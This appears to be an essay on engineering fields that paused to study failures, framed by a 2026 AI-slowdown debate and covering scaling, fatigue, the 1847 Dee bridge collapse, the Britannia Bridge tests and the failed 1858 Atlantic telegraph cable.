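# When engineering fields stopped to understand before building further: historical cases, their triggers and their costs

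## What it means for a field to stop and study

Engineers mostly learn by building something, watching how it behaves, and making the next one longer, faster or lighter. Occasionally, after a disaster or when they suspected one might happen, people in a field have halted or limited their most ambitious work until someone could explain what had gone wrong or what might. Other fields have met similar trouble and kept going. British railway engineers faced this choice in the 1840s over iron bridges, and aircraft makers faced it in the 1950s over the first jet airliner. Biologists faced it in the 1970s over recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and have faced it again over mirror bacteria, proposed cells whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life.

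Artificial intelligence developers face the same choice in 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei thinks this made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, and nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. He thinks there is now plenty to study. On November 30, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

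Writers on the subject use the word "pause" loosely, so this section first defines some terms. *Capability work* makes a technology larger, faster or more powerful. *Understanding* is the ability to predict when and why a design will fail, beyond the range already tried. The range matters most in this definition. A builder with forty sound thirty-metre bridges has good evidence that bridges of that length stand up, but he can't predict from that alone what will happen at sixty metres.

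A *pause for understanding* is a halt or limit on capability work, meant to last until people have answered stated questions about safety. A *moratorium* is a pause that a whole field agrees to or that an authority orders across the field. Anthropic's delay is not a moratorium, because it is inside a single firm. *Grounding* an aircraft type means withdrawing it from service. An *exit condition* is the finding, test or rule that must be in place before the paused work resumes. For example, work might resume once a full-size wing has survived a hundred thousand bendings, which anyone can check. A restart date alone, such as six months from now, is not an exit condition.

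### Stress, factor of safety and fatigue

Many of the cases concern things that break, so some basic materials science helps in understanding them. *Stress* is force divided by the area that carries it. If a hundred kilograms hangs from a rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre, the stress in the rod is ten times what it would be in a rod of ten square centimetres. A given material fails at a roughly known stress, so the engineer has to work out how high the stress gets at the worst spot, which is often a corner. In *Why Things Break*, the engineer and historian Henry Petroski (2007) compares stress gathering at a sharp corner to dust gathering in a crevice.

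The *factor of safety* is the load at which a part should fail, divided by the greatest load expected in use. A hook that should break at 150 kilograms and is expected to carry at most 100 has a factor of 1.5. That is also the standard figure for aircraft, though nobody derived it from theory. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that it entered American military requirements in 1930 because aeroplanes with about that margin were flying safely, although no statistics could support it at the time.

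The safety factor of 1.5 allows for a gust stronger than the designers planned for, or a plate slightly thinner than the one in their calculations. It does not allow for a mistake in the calculations or a bad design, and Modlin and Zipay warn that even a high factor cannot make up for either. A margin therefore protects a structure against larger loads of the kinds its designers considered, not against kinds they overlooked. Margins also add weight and expense, and after a run of successes there is always a case for trimming them. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would have saved about a tenth of the structural weight of aluminium aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s.

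*Fatigue* is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. A wire bent back and forth until it snaps fails this way. UNSW's *Fatigue failure* describes how a crack starts, usually at the surface, and lengthens as the loads repeat, until the remaining metal can no longer carry even an ordinary load and the part breaks all at once. An axle can therefore pass every test on the day it leaves the factory, run for years, and then fail under a load it has carried a hundred thousand times. IEEE's *Fatigue* estimates that fatigue causes 50 to 90 percent of all structural failures of metal in service.

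Railways drew attention to the problem. In May 1842 a locomotive axle broke on a train to Paris, and at least 55 passengers died at Meudon, as Kiel University's *Fatigue* recounts. The next year the Scottish engineer William Rankine advised makers to shape their axles with gradual rather than abrupt changes of diameter. His advice was good, but the accepted explanation of the breakages, that repeated use slowly turned fibrous iron into weaker crystals, was wrong, and Petroski notes that it prevailed for the rest of the century. Engineers can have a remedy that works and still lack understanding in the sense above, which they discover when they apply the remedy somewhere new.

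### Why a larger copy can fail

Galileo set out the basic difficulty in 1638, in the opening passage of *Two New Sciences*, reprinted in Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*. The scene is the Venetian shipyard, where an old workman has explained that a big ship needs heavier props at its launch than a small one because it could otherwise break under its own weight. Sagredo, one of the speakers in the dialogue, does not believe it. He makes the natural mistake of reasoning that, since a triangle has the same properties at any size, a large machine should be strong enough if a small one with the same proportions is.

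An oak beam four metres long and twenty centimetres square, resting on a support at each end, weighs about 112 kilograms. If every dimension is doubled, the beam contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much wood and weighs about 896 kilograms. Its cross-section, the face that a saw cut would expose, has only 2 × 2 = 4 times the area, so the stress from the beam's weight doubles.

(Strictly, a beam on two supports bends under its own weight, so the full sum is a little longer. The bending effect depends on weight times length and goes up sixteenfold. The resistance to bending depends on width times depth squared and goes up eightfold. The answer is again two.)

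A builder who judges only by results can miss a shrinking factor of safety. Suppose a beam of some weak material can bear six times the stress that its own weight produces. Doubling all its dimensions reduces this factor of safety to three, and doubling them again reduces it to 1.5. The builder has now seen three beams stand, but a fourth, eight times the length of the first, would have a factor of 0.75 and break under its own weight. Fowler (2006), in *Scaling*, gives the same calculation for a chandelier on a rope that is only just strong enough. If both double in every dimension, the rope can hold four times as much, but the chandelier weighs eight times as much.

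Making a machine larger does not always make it work worse. Galileo gives the example of clocks, which can be made to keep better time on a large scale than on a small one. To predict the effect of a change in size, an engineer has to know which quantities grow faster than others, and a record of past successes does not contain that information.

Most of the famous collapses came from effects less obvious than weight, which nobody was accounting for. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, they found that in the best-known bridge failures, something that hardly mattered in the early, small examples of a design grew with scale until the bridge's survival depended on it. The designers had followed the accepted method and had not skimped on strength, but the profession had forgotten where the method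 stopped being valid, and someone eventually used it beyond that point.

Two footbridges show the process in cases where nobody died. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footfalls. This had never caused trouble on earlier footbridges, but by the end of the 1990s designers were making footbridges long and light. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened in Paris in 1999, its engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to shake. The test evidently missed the sideways motion, because the bridge swayed when the public first used it and closed the same day. London's Millennium Bridge stayed open for three days in June 2000. Once its deck began to move, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Petroski, who describes both cases in American Scientist (2004), points out that the bridges look nothing alike,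 one being an arch and the other a low suspension bridge. The designers of both had left the sideways force of walking out of the loads they considered. The London bridge reopened in February 2002, after a retrofit.

### Four situations that pass for one

In a *voluntary moratorium*, the people who do the work agree to stop. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to arrange one in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, though he asked colleagues only to withhold their papers, not to stop their experiments. Some refused because they wanted the credit. He then proposed that journals register papers on arrival and delay printing the risky ones, and a few journals did. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* records that Soviet physicists noticed American fission papers becoming scarcer, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed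 Moscow harder.

A *stop ordered by an authority* does not depend on agreement. One example is Italy's ban on nuclear power, which Korzekwa (2023) cites in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Such an order counts as a pause for understanding only if it leaves something to find out and lets people study it. Informal pressure can also fail to meet these conditions. Korzekwa describes a circular problem in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. Opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown them to be safe, and nobody has shown that because opponents have prevented even small experiments.

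Sometimes construction stops because of *war or lack of money*, and somebody happens to work out what went wrong in the meantime. Nobody decided to wait for an answer, and the work might well have restarted without one, so it is misleading to call this a pause, as writers often do. The ten years between the fall of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in 1940 and the opening of its replacement were partly a gap of this kind.

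It is hard to tell afterwards why people stopped developing a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many of these cases, while real concern about risk or treaty commitments seems to explain only a few. Maas also warns that when a technology never arrives, people tend to conclude that it could never have worked, and so overlook a genuine decision to hold back.

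The remaining possibility is *carrying on while investigating*. Engineers did this with cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables fixed directly to the towers. Through the 1990s the cables on several of these bridges shook badly, sometimes worse in rain, and nobody fully understood the aerodynamics. Engineers fitted dampers, which worked, and went on to build longer spans. In his American Scientist article, Petroski worried that the dampers had given bridge builders more confidence than the science yet justified, though no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed dramatically when he wrote.

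### The questions, and the choice of cases

The same questions apply to every case:

1. What triggered the stop: an accident, or a danger that somebody foresaw?
2. Who enforced it, and could they punish anyone who ignored it?
3. What exactly stopped? (Szilard's plan would have left every laboratory running.)
4. What did people learn that they could not have predicted before?
5. What ended it? Work may resume because someone has met an exit condition, or only because patience ran out.
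6. What did it cost?

Cost is the hardest of these to establish. The relevant measure is the *counterfactual cost*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pause. Most of it never appears in anyone's accounts. Korzekwa gives the example of vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics stood in the way. A pause can also slow learning. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, which Korzekwa thinks made the industry slower to learn how to build them both safely and cheaply.

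The main cases share two features. The technology was growing in size or power when the trouble came, and the episode left a public record full enough to answer most of the questions. Some fields that did not stop serve as a comparison. This selection favours famous cases, which are a biased sample because disasters get inquiries. Engineers who stretched a design without trouble, or became uneasy and quietly went back to the old one, leave very little in the archives. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study, and he suspects that many more left no record.

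The bridge collapses show how a small, memorable set of cases can mislead people. The much-repeated pattern of a major bridge failure about every thirty years, from 1847 to 1970, rests on half a dozen of Sibly and Walker's 143 accidents. Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a talking point. Petroski went further and expected the next failure around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge. When none fell, he counted the two swaying footbridges instead. The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's account of *how* designs go wrong very well, but they are weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle, since with enough kinds of bridge to choose from, some trouble will turn up near any date.

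Cases of restraint have their own selection problem. Korzekwa's group looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but pursued slowly or not at all. It settled on geoengineering, nuclear power and the deliberate-infection trials, where the potential benefits were worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. But Korzekwa concedes that it is often unclear who could have captured those benefits, and he calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting temptation. A drug company that could not have earned much from an earlier vaccine gave up little by waiting, so its waiting is poor evidence of how companies with a great deal to gain would act.

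## Iron railway bridges in the 1840s

In the mid-1840s Robert Stephenson, one of Britain's leading railway engineers, was designing two iron bridges for the Chester and Holyhead Railway in North Wales. He crossed the River Dee at Chester with a kind of girder that he and his colleagues had used for years. One of the girders broke under a train in May 1847, about seven months after the bridge opened, and five people died. The Menai Strait required spans of more than 400 feet (120 metres), far longer than any existing girder could span. Stephenson's collaborators spent over a year breaking test models before they settled the bridge's main proportions. The Britannia Bridge opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire in 1970.

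### The girder at Chester

A loaded beam sags slightly, which squeezes its upper part and stretches its lower part. Cast iron, which is poured molten into a mould, is very strong when squeezed but weak when stretched. It also snaps with little warning, and large castings often contain hidden flaws. Engineers therefore kept plain cast-iron girders short. Petroski puts the usual limit at about 35 feet.

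Railway engineers needed longer girders than that, because a line has to stay nearly level and leave headroom for whatever passes below. One solution was the trussed girder. Engineers bolted castings end to end and added rods of wrought iron, which is tougher and resists stretching well. The rods sloped down from each end of the girder to its lower edge and ran level through the middle. Workmen tightened them with screws. The rods were meant to carry the pull that the bottom of the casting could not bear.

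The engineer William Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, dates the first of these girders to about 1839, when Stephenson and George Bidder spanned 60 feet over the River Lea near London. The Dee girders, designed six or seven years later, spanned 98 feet. Each consisted of three castings and was only 3 feet 9 inches deep, about a twenty-sixth of its span. Stephenson had first planned to cross the river on five brick arches, but abandoned them when he came to doubt the foundations. Petroski calls the Dee bridge the longest of its type ever made, and writes that designers lengthened the spans and accepted lower factors of safety because the shorter bridges had stood.

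Charles Pasley, the army engineer who inspected new railways for the government, approved the Dee bridge in October 1846. According to *Army Architects* (Weiler, 1987), he later explained that he had expected it to stand because a similar bridge at York was standing and the Dee girders were deeper in proportion than those of shorter span. He was reasoning from smaller structures to a larger one, as Sagredo does in Galileo's shipyard, but with a correction for depth.

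There had been warnings. One of the Dee girders had already cracked through its bottom edge, and Stephenson had replaced it without Pasley's knowledge. A painter working on the bridge had measured a girder, apparently the same one, bending by five and a half inches. In April 1847, a month before the collapse, the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed a trussed beam that had failed in a Manchester mill. William Fairbairn, an engineer and ironmaster, blamed the rods for weakening the casting. Stephenson and other engineers who used such beams answered that somebody had put the rods in the wrong place and miscalculated the strength. Pasley, an expert on cement, blamed the mortar in the walls.

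On 24 May 1847 the railway company laid about 18 tons of broken stone over the bridge's timber deck, because cinders from an engine had recently burnt down a bridge on another line. As the next train crossed the last of the three spans, the girder on its left broke into three pieces. The engine got across, but the carriages fell 36 feet into the river.

### Why it fell

Stephenson told the coroner's inquest that the tender, the wagon carrying the engine's fuel, had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. Several eminent engineers supported his account. Stephenson also said that he had heard the objection that the casting and the rods would not work together, but that experiments had satisfied him it was unfounded.

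Eyewitnesses contradicted the story of a blow, and so did the government's two investigators, Captain Lintorn Simmons of the Royal Engineers and the civil engineer James Walker. They reported that neither the casting nor the rods could carry the load alone, so the girder was strong enough only if the two shared it properly, and that nobody could be sure they did. In Weiler's summary, they thought that months of loads close to the breaking weight had gradually weakened the iron, and that it then broke under the new stone and the moving train. The jury agreed and called for an official inquiry into all such bridges, of which there were about a hundred.

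Stephenson later accepted much of this. In an essay of 1859, which Pole quotes, he explained that the stiff casting could break before the rods had stretched enough to carry half their intended load. Pole identifies a more specific fault at Chester, where the ends of the rods stood about four feet above the top of the girder with nothing solid between them. Under a heavy load, the rods pulled these ends towards each other and crushed the top of the casting. Pole considers the shape of the two fractures proof of this.

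Modern writers have proposed other mechanisms. *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847* (An Engineer's Aspect, 2009) quotes Petroski's 1994 view that the off-centre pull of the rods had made the girder liable to twist and buckle. Peter Lewis of the Open University suspects fatigue, a newer theory that Petroski was reporting by 2007. The girders had a decorative moulding with sharp corners, where stress would concentrate and a crack could lengthen with every train. A milkman named Thomas Jones swore that he saw the crack open from the bottom, which supports Lewis's theory over Pole's. But Jones was about seven hundred yards away, and some of the broken iron was lost in the river, so the question will probably stay open. All these explanations except Stephenson's first one put the fault in the design, and on any of them the safety margin at 98 feet was much smaller than the design's users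 believed.

### Breaking models for the Menai Strait

At the Menai Strait the Admiralty insisted on full headroom for ships across the whole channel, which ruled out the cast-iron arches that Stephenson had first proposed. Suspension bridges had proved too unsteady for trains. In April 1845 Stephenson asked Fairbairn whether trains could run inside a huge tube of riveted wrought-iron plates, perhaps with chains to help support it. There were no drawings or calculations. Fairbairn took charge of the experiments and was free to try whatever shapes he liked.

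Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* reports that Fairbairn tested nine round tubes, five elliptical and ten rectangular at his works in Millwall. They were between about 17 and 30 feet long and 7 to 24 inches across. The round tubes lost their shape under severe loads, so he turned to rectangular ones. More importantly, the top of almost every tube gave way first, while the bottom still had strength to spare. Engineers used to cast iron would have expected the bottom to fail first.

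Fairbairn first thickened the top. Then he made it hollow, because a thin flat plate buckles easily when its edges are pushed together, and the same metal formed into cells is much stiffer. On 14 October 1845 he broke a tube with a corrugated top and found that the top and bottom now failed at nearly the same load, so little metal was wasted in either. By Fairbairn's account, almost every serious difficulty ended that day. The finished bridges had a row of rectangular cells along the top.

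Tests on the small tubes could show which shape was best, but not how strong a full-size tube would be. As with the oak beam, a one-sixth scale model's own weight stresses it only a sixth as much. Fairbairn therefore brought in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson, an authority on the strength of iron beams, to derive formulas for scaling up the results. In February 1846 Stephenson told the railway's directors that the experiments had settled the shape of the tube and where the metal should go, but not its absolute strength. Hodgkinson wanted to keep the chains as a support, while Fairbairn was sure that the tube could do without them. Stephenson had the masonry designed to work with or without chains.

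Fairbairn built a model one-sixth the size of the real tube, 75 feet long and four and a half feet high. His men hung weights on it until it failed, replaced the damaged part with plates of altered strength and loaded it again. They did this seven times. By the middle of July 1846 they had settled the main proportions, though smaller details remained undecided until the spring of 1847. In January 1848 they tested the first full-size tube, made for a sister bridge at Conway, by loading it with a considerable weight before lifting it into place. Fairbairn reported that it behaved as he had expected from the model.

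It took about fifteen months to settle the main design and roughly two years to settle all of it. Other work went on alongside the tests, so this was not a full pause. The contract drawings were ready by the autumn of 1846, and the contracts allowed for changes as test results came in. In *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*, Fairbairn stressed that it would have been imprudent for the company to commit an immense sum while scientific and engineering opinion was so divided. He wrote the book after resigning in a dispute over his position, partly to establish his share of the credit, so his recollection that he had been right about the chains all along deserves some caution. But the engineers did drop the chains, and the tubes stood without them.

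Stephenson tested first at Menai but not at Chester, largely because the circumstances differed. The two bridges therefore don't amount to an experiment, even though they shared a designer, a railway and a period. At Menai everyone could see that the design was new. A parliamentary committee questioned it, the shareholders were waiting for a report, and Stephenson had no earlier bridge to point to. At Chester he could point to several. The Dee girder was also outside the range already tried, but only by a few tens of feet, and it looked like ordinary work.

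The knowledge from one project also did not reach the other. Fairbairn wrote to Stephenson on 6 August 1845 that the tops of his tubes were weak, and Pole thinks the Dee girders date from that year or early 1846. If Pole is right about the collapse, Stephenson's office was designing a girder that would fail at the top while Stephenson had Fairbairn's letter. He had some excuse, because a thin riveted tube and a thick casting do not look like the same problem.

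### The Royal Commission

The government acted quickly after the inquest. It told the Commons on 24 June 1847 (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates) that the railway commissioners, who oversaw the lines, had asked every company for a list of its cast-iron bridges. The commissioners recommended that companies prop up any bridge whose safety they doubted and run trains over it slowly until a commission of scientists and engineers had reported. This was only advice about the use of existing bridges, and it did not stop anyone from building new ones in cast iron.

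The government appointed the Royal Commission that August. According to Weiler's summary of its terms of reference, trains had become too heavy and fast for existing knowledge of materials, the necessary experiments were too large for any individual to pay for, and the country could not wait to learn from accidents. Hodgkinson was a member. Two officers of the Royal Engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, carried out the key experiments at Portsmouth dockyard.

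James began by breaking plain bars under steady loads. He found that the thicker the casting, the further its strength fell below the calculated figure, because the centre was soft. Founders usually judged their iron by breaking bars one inch square, which overstated the strength of thicker castings. The Commission recommended test bars as thick as the castings they represented.

To test repeated bending, James and Galton built a machine in which revolving cams repeatedly pushed a cast-iron bar down and suddenly released it. They concluded that bars could not take repeated loads of a third of their breaking weight without damage. The usual rule allowed loads of a quarter of the breaking weight, a factor of safety of four, which was not far below the level where damage began. The Commission recommended a sixth. James and Galton also ran the test on a wrought-iron box girder and saw no effect.

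To test the effect of moving loads, the Commission laid 90 feet of track on a scaffold and ran a loaded two-axle carriage across iron bars about four hundred times. At the higher speeds, the bars bent up to three times as far as they did under the same weight standing still. But when the Commission tested two real bridges, at Ewell and Godstone, the effect was far smaller. Robert Willis, a Cambridge professor on the Commission, ran further experiments and consulted the mathematician George Stokes, but they found no conclusive explanation. The Commission advised engineers to allow for the extra bending only in bridges shorter than 40 feet. Without the two field trials, it might have recommended making long bridges far stronger than necessary.

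The report, published in 1849, was weakest on trussed girders, the type that had prompted the inquiry. Weiler finds that, apart from some incomplete preliminary tests by James, the Commission ran no experiments on them and relied almost entirely on the testimony of practising engineers, many of whom had built them. It advised great skill and caution in their use but did not condemn them. It declined to give an opinion on wrought-iron plate girders because nobody yet knew how they would withstand years of vibration and temperature changes.

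The Commission also proposed no binding rules. Stephenson, one of its main witnesses, welcomed a collection of facts but said that confining engineers to conclusions drawn from them would "hamper the profession very much". His rival Isambard Kingdom Brunel objected more strongly. He argued that official rules would stifle the best engineers, who had no time to fight them, and protect incompetent ones, who could follow every rule and still blunder. He also doubted that the Commission could foresee how iron would improve. The Commission agreed that legislating the forms and proportions of iron structures would be highly inadvisable while the field was so young.

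Brunel had a point, since wrought iron was about to replace the material the Commission had mainly studied. But Stephenson had told the inquest that he was confident in the Dee girder, which arguably weakens his plea for professional freedom.

### What happened to cast iron, and to the rules

Engineers continued to build cast-iron bridges. Stephenson put sloping struts under the remaining Dee girders and strengthened others of the same kind. Also in 1847, he designed 96-foot trussed girders for a railway over the Arno in Italy, adding a solid piece of cast iron between the ends of the rods to resist the inward pull. Pole reports that the bridges strengthened in that way never showed signs of failure.

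Wrought-iron girders replaced the trussed girder, and the change had begun before the collapse. Stephenson ordered a 60-foot road bridge with hollow wrought-iron girders at Chalk Farm in London in July 1846, and it was finished two months before the Dee bridge fell. Fairbairn took more than a hundred orders for such bridges within a few years, and by 1870 he had built or designed nearly a thousand. The collapse gave engineers a reason to distrust cast iron, but without the Menai experiments they would have had much less to replace it with. *Britannia Bridge* (Rosenberg and Vincenti, 1978) uses the Menai project as a case study in how technological knowledge arises and spreads. Plain cast-iron girders, without rods, stayed in use on many shorter spans. One broke at Wootton in Warwickshire in 1861 and killed two men, and others failed later at Inverythan and Norwood Junction.

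The inspectors, meanwhile, had changed their methods. In December 1849 the railway commissioners sent them the new report and told them to flag any bridge that seemed weaker than the report recommended. Later that month Simmons examined a new bridge at Torksey, on the River Trent, where the engineer John Fowler had used wrought-iron box girders over two spans of 130 feet. Simmons refused to pass it, and the commissioners postponed its opening.

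Fowler complained that Simmons had applied the limit of one-sixth, which the Commission had meant only for cast iron. Simmons denied this. When pressed to judge the bridge against others of its kind, as Pasley would have done, he replied that the type was too new and proposed limiting the stress in the metal to five tons per square inch instead. Fowler's side then used wooden models to show that the bridge met this limit, because its girders ran unbroken over the middle pier, which made them stronger than two separate spans. Simmons still wanted a full-scale trial. After one in March 1850, he accepted the bridge with a restriction on the weight of ballast, and it opened on 25 April, four months late.

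Much of the quarrel came from poor communication, because Fowler had mentioned the unbroken girders to Simmons only in passing. But Simmons's figure of five tons per square inch lasted, and in 1859 the Board of Trade, which by then supervised the railways, put it into the printed requirements that its inspectors used. The requirements had doubtful legal standing, but engineers were working to a fixed rule ten years after their profession had persuaded the Commission against such rules.

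## Ocean telegraph cables after the failure of 1858

On 5 August 1858 two ships finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. It carried messages, slowly and with many interruptions, for about three weeks before its insulation failed. Nobody tried to lay another cable across the Atlantic until 1865, and the first lasting one was laid in 1866. In the meantime, a joint committee of the British government and the cable's owners investigated why undersea cables kept failing. Two of its members, William Fairbairn and Douglas Galton, had done similar investigations of iron bridges.

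Companies went on laying cables elsewhere after the 1858 failure, and the Atlantic cable's owners would have tried again sooner if they could have raised the money, so the industry did not stop building in order to study.

### Why a long cable blurs its signals

An undersea cable of the 1850s was a copper wire coated in gutta-percha, a tree gum that insulates well under water but softens in heat. Iron wires around the outside gave it strength. The copper and the seawater are two conductors separated by a thin layer of insulation, so they store electric charge. A current sent from Ireland has to charge the cable before much of it reaches Newfoundland, and the charge drains away slowly afterwards. A sharp pulse therefore arrives late and spread out, and if the operator sends the next one too soon, the two overlap. Telegraph engineers called this effect *retardation*.

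The delay depends on the cable's *resistance*, which measures how strongly the wire opposes a current, and its *capacitance*, which measures how much charge the cable stores for each volt applied to it. The time needed to charge a circuit grows with the product of the two. If each mile has resistance *r* and capacitance *c*, a cable of length *L* has total resistance *rL* and total capacitance *cL*, so the delay grows as *rL* × *cL*, or *rcL*². William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out the theory in his 1855 paper *On the theory of the electric telegraph*, and the result became known as the law of squares.

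A cable 2,000 nautical miles long, roughly the width of the Atlantic, has 20 times the resistance and 20 times the capacitance of a cable of the same make that is 100 nautical miles long, so its delay is 400 times as long. Moyle (2015), in *The Telegraphic Life*, reproduces a curve of the voltage at the far end as a pulse arrives and dies away. The curve has the same shape for both cables, but it spans about a hundredth of a second on the short one and four seconds on the long one.

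Doubling the diameter of both the wire and its insulation makes a cable carry signals faster, because it cuts the resistance per mile to a quarter and leaves the capacitance, which depends on the ratio of the two diameters, unchanged. But a cable six times as long has to be six times as thick to keep the same speed, so each mile needs 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha.

### Whitehouse against Thomson

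In 1855 Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, joined the separate wires inside two new cables into a 1,125-mile circuit, sent pulses through it and concluded that retardation was no serious obstacle. Thomson disagreed, pointing to a 300-mile cable under the Black Sea that carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and, because retardation grows with the square of the length, 36 times as slow.

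Whitehouse replied in August 1856 with measurements (Hunt 2020, *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*). The first detectable current took 0.79 seconds to pass through 498 miles of wire and 1.42 seconds to pass through 1,020. The length had roughly doubled, so by the law of squares the delay should have increased about fourfold, but it had not even doubled. Whitehouse called the law "a fiction of the schools". He also sent a current through three of the wires at once, treating them as one thicker wire, and the delay increased.

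Thomson answered that Whitehouse was not measuring what the theory described, because when an instrument first detects a current depends on the battery and the instrument's sensitivity as well as on the cable. Three separately insulated wires were also not equivalent to one thick wire. Together they have a third of the resistance of one of them alone but three times the capacitance, so the product of resistance and capacitance is the same.

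Thomson had also made a mistake, blaming the Black Sea cable's slowness on retardation. He now calculated that with better instruments it could have carried about 100 words a minute, and that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness should carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, enough to make a profit. Whitehouse treated this as a surrender. He had a point about the cable's commercial prospects, but Thomson was right about the physics, which determined how engineers should design a long cable. In December 1856 Thomson joined the board of the Atlantic Telegraph Company, which already employed Whitehouse as its electrician.

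### A cable made in a hurry

The company's main promoter was Cyrus Field, an American who had made his money in paper. The company's prospectus of November 1856 promised a working cable by the following summer. Whitehouse later said that he had asked for three months to test samples and that Field had replied "Pooh, nonsense". Three men, none of them a cable engineer, took ten days to recommend a design with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile, and they set no electrical requirements. The chief engineer, Charles Tilston Bright, later said he had wanted nearly four times as much copper.

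Even Michael Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, added to the confusion. In January 1857 he told a meeting of engineers that a larger wire would increase the delay because it took more electricity to charge. He had considered the capacitance but not the resistance.

That spring Thomson tested copper wire from several makers and was surprised to find that some of it conducted nearly twice as well as the rest. His discovery came too late for the first 2,500 miles of cable. In June part of the cable lay in hot sun outside the factory, and its gutta-percha insulation melted in places. Hunt notes that the copper often settled off centre there, sometimes leaving only a thin layer of insulation on one side.

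The first attempt to lay the cable, in August 1857, ended when the cable snapped after 335 miles. The company needed 900 more miles of cable, and this time Thomson persuaded the board to specify the conductivity of the copper. No cable contract had specified an electrical property before. The manufacturer charged £42 a mile instead of £40. But most of the cable was old stock, which spent the winter in open sheds where nobody could test it under water.

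After a violent storm and three more breaks, the ships completed the crossing on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse took charge of the Irish end. He sent signals with induction coils five feet long, which produced about 2,000 volts, because he wanted currents strong enough to work a recording device he had designed. The device hardly ever worked, so the operators turned to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, in which a very weak current tilts a tiny mirror and moves a spot of light. They used it to read the first words from Newfoundland on 10 August.

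The signals kept fading. Whitehouse was sure the fault lay in the harbour and defied the directors by having the cable hauled up there. They dismissed him on 17 August. Thomson's tests placed the main fault 200 to 400 miles out, in water too deep for repairs, and by early September the cable was effectively dead.

### Blaming Whitehouse

The company blamed Whitehouse for nearly everything. *Redeeming Failure* (2020), a companion chapter to Hunt's, argues that supporters of ocean telegraphy had reason to blame him because critics were claiming that an ocean cable was impossible. If one man's blunders had ruined the 1858 cable, investors could reasonably pay for another. Blaming Whitehouse also protected Field, who had set the timetable.

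The evidence against Whitehouse's coils is good, but it does not prove that they caused the original fault. The telegraph engineer Cromwell Varley pricked the insulation of a test wire with a needle, put the wire in seawater and connected it to the coils. The current burned the pinprick into a hole nearly a tenth of an inch across. The experiment showed that high voltage could make a flaw much worse, but not that it would puncture sound insulation. The cable had shown signs of a possible flaw while the ships were still at sea. Thomson wrote in 1860 that the imperfect cable would still have been working if nobody had ever used more than twenty ordinary battery cells on it.

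In *The Story of the Atlantic Cable*, Bright (1903) claims that the engineers handed over the cable in perfect condition and that the electrician, Whitehouse, then destroyed it. Bright was the chief engineer's son, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the melted gutta-percha. Hunt thinks Whitehouse deserved a substantial share of the blame but not almost all of it, which seems fair. Whitehouse had asked for more testing and preferred thicker insulation. But he had misled the directors by sending them paper slips that appeared to come from his recorder, when an operator had made them while watching Thomson's galvanometer.

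If the coils alone had caused the failure, the company could lay the same thin cable again and use weaker batteries.

### The Red Sea line and the Joint Committee

The government also had to explain the failure of a cable from Suez to Karachi, which it had promised to subsidise unconditionally because it urgently wanted better communication with India. The contractors laid the first half in 1859 and the second in 1860. The seabed was very uneven in places, but they left almost no slack, as little as 0.1 per cent on the second half. The sections broke down one by one, and nobody ever got a complete message through the whole line.

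According to Bright, the country paid £36,000 a year until shortly before 1903. Moyle gives the subsidy as £800,000 over fifty years. Fifty years of payments at Bright's rate would come to £1.8 million, but £36,000 is exactly 4.5 per cent of £800,000, so Moyle's figure was probably the capital on which the government had guaranteed a return rather than the total it paid.

The Joint Committee formed in the autumn of 1859. Robert Stephenson was a member but died before it heard any evidence. The Board of Trade's active members were Galton (chairman), Fairbairn, the engineer George Bidder and the physicist Charles Wheatstone. The company's members were Varley, the company secretary George Saward, and the brothers Edwin and Latimer Clark, both telegraph engineers. Moyle judges that Wheatstone was the only government nominee who understood cable technology. The committee therefore relied heavily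 on people chosen by a company whose own cable had failed, and three of those people also testified before it.

The committee held 22 sittings and questioned more than forty people, including Thomson, Whitehouse, manufacturers and naval officers. It also commissioned experiments:

- The chemist Augustus Matthiessen showed that impurities accounted for the wide differences in copper's conductivity, and that adding another substance to pure copper never improved it.
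- Fairbairn found that high pressure, like that of the deep sea, made gutta-percha a better insulator.
- Wheatstone studied how cables store charge.
- Other engineers tested the strength of many kinds of outer covering.

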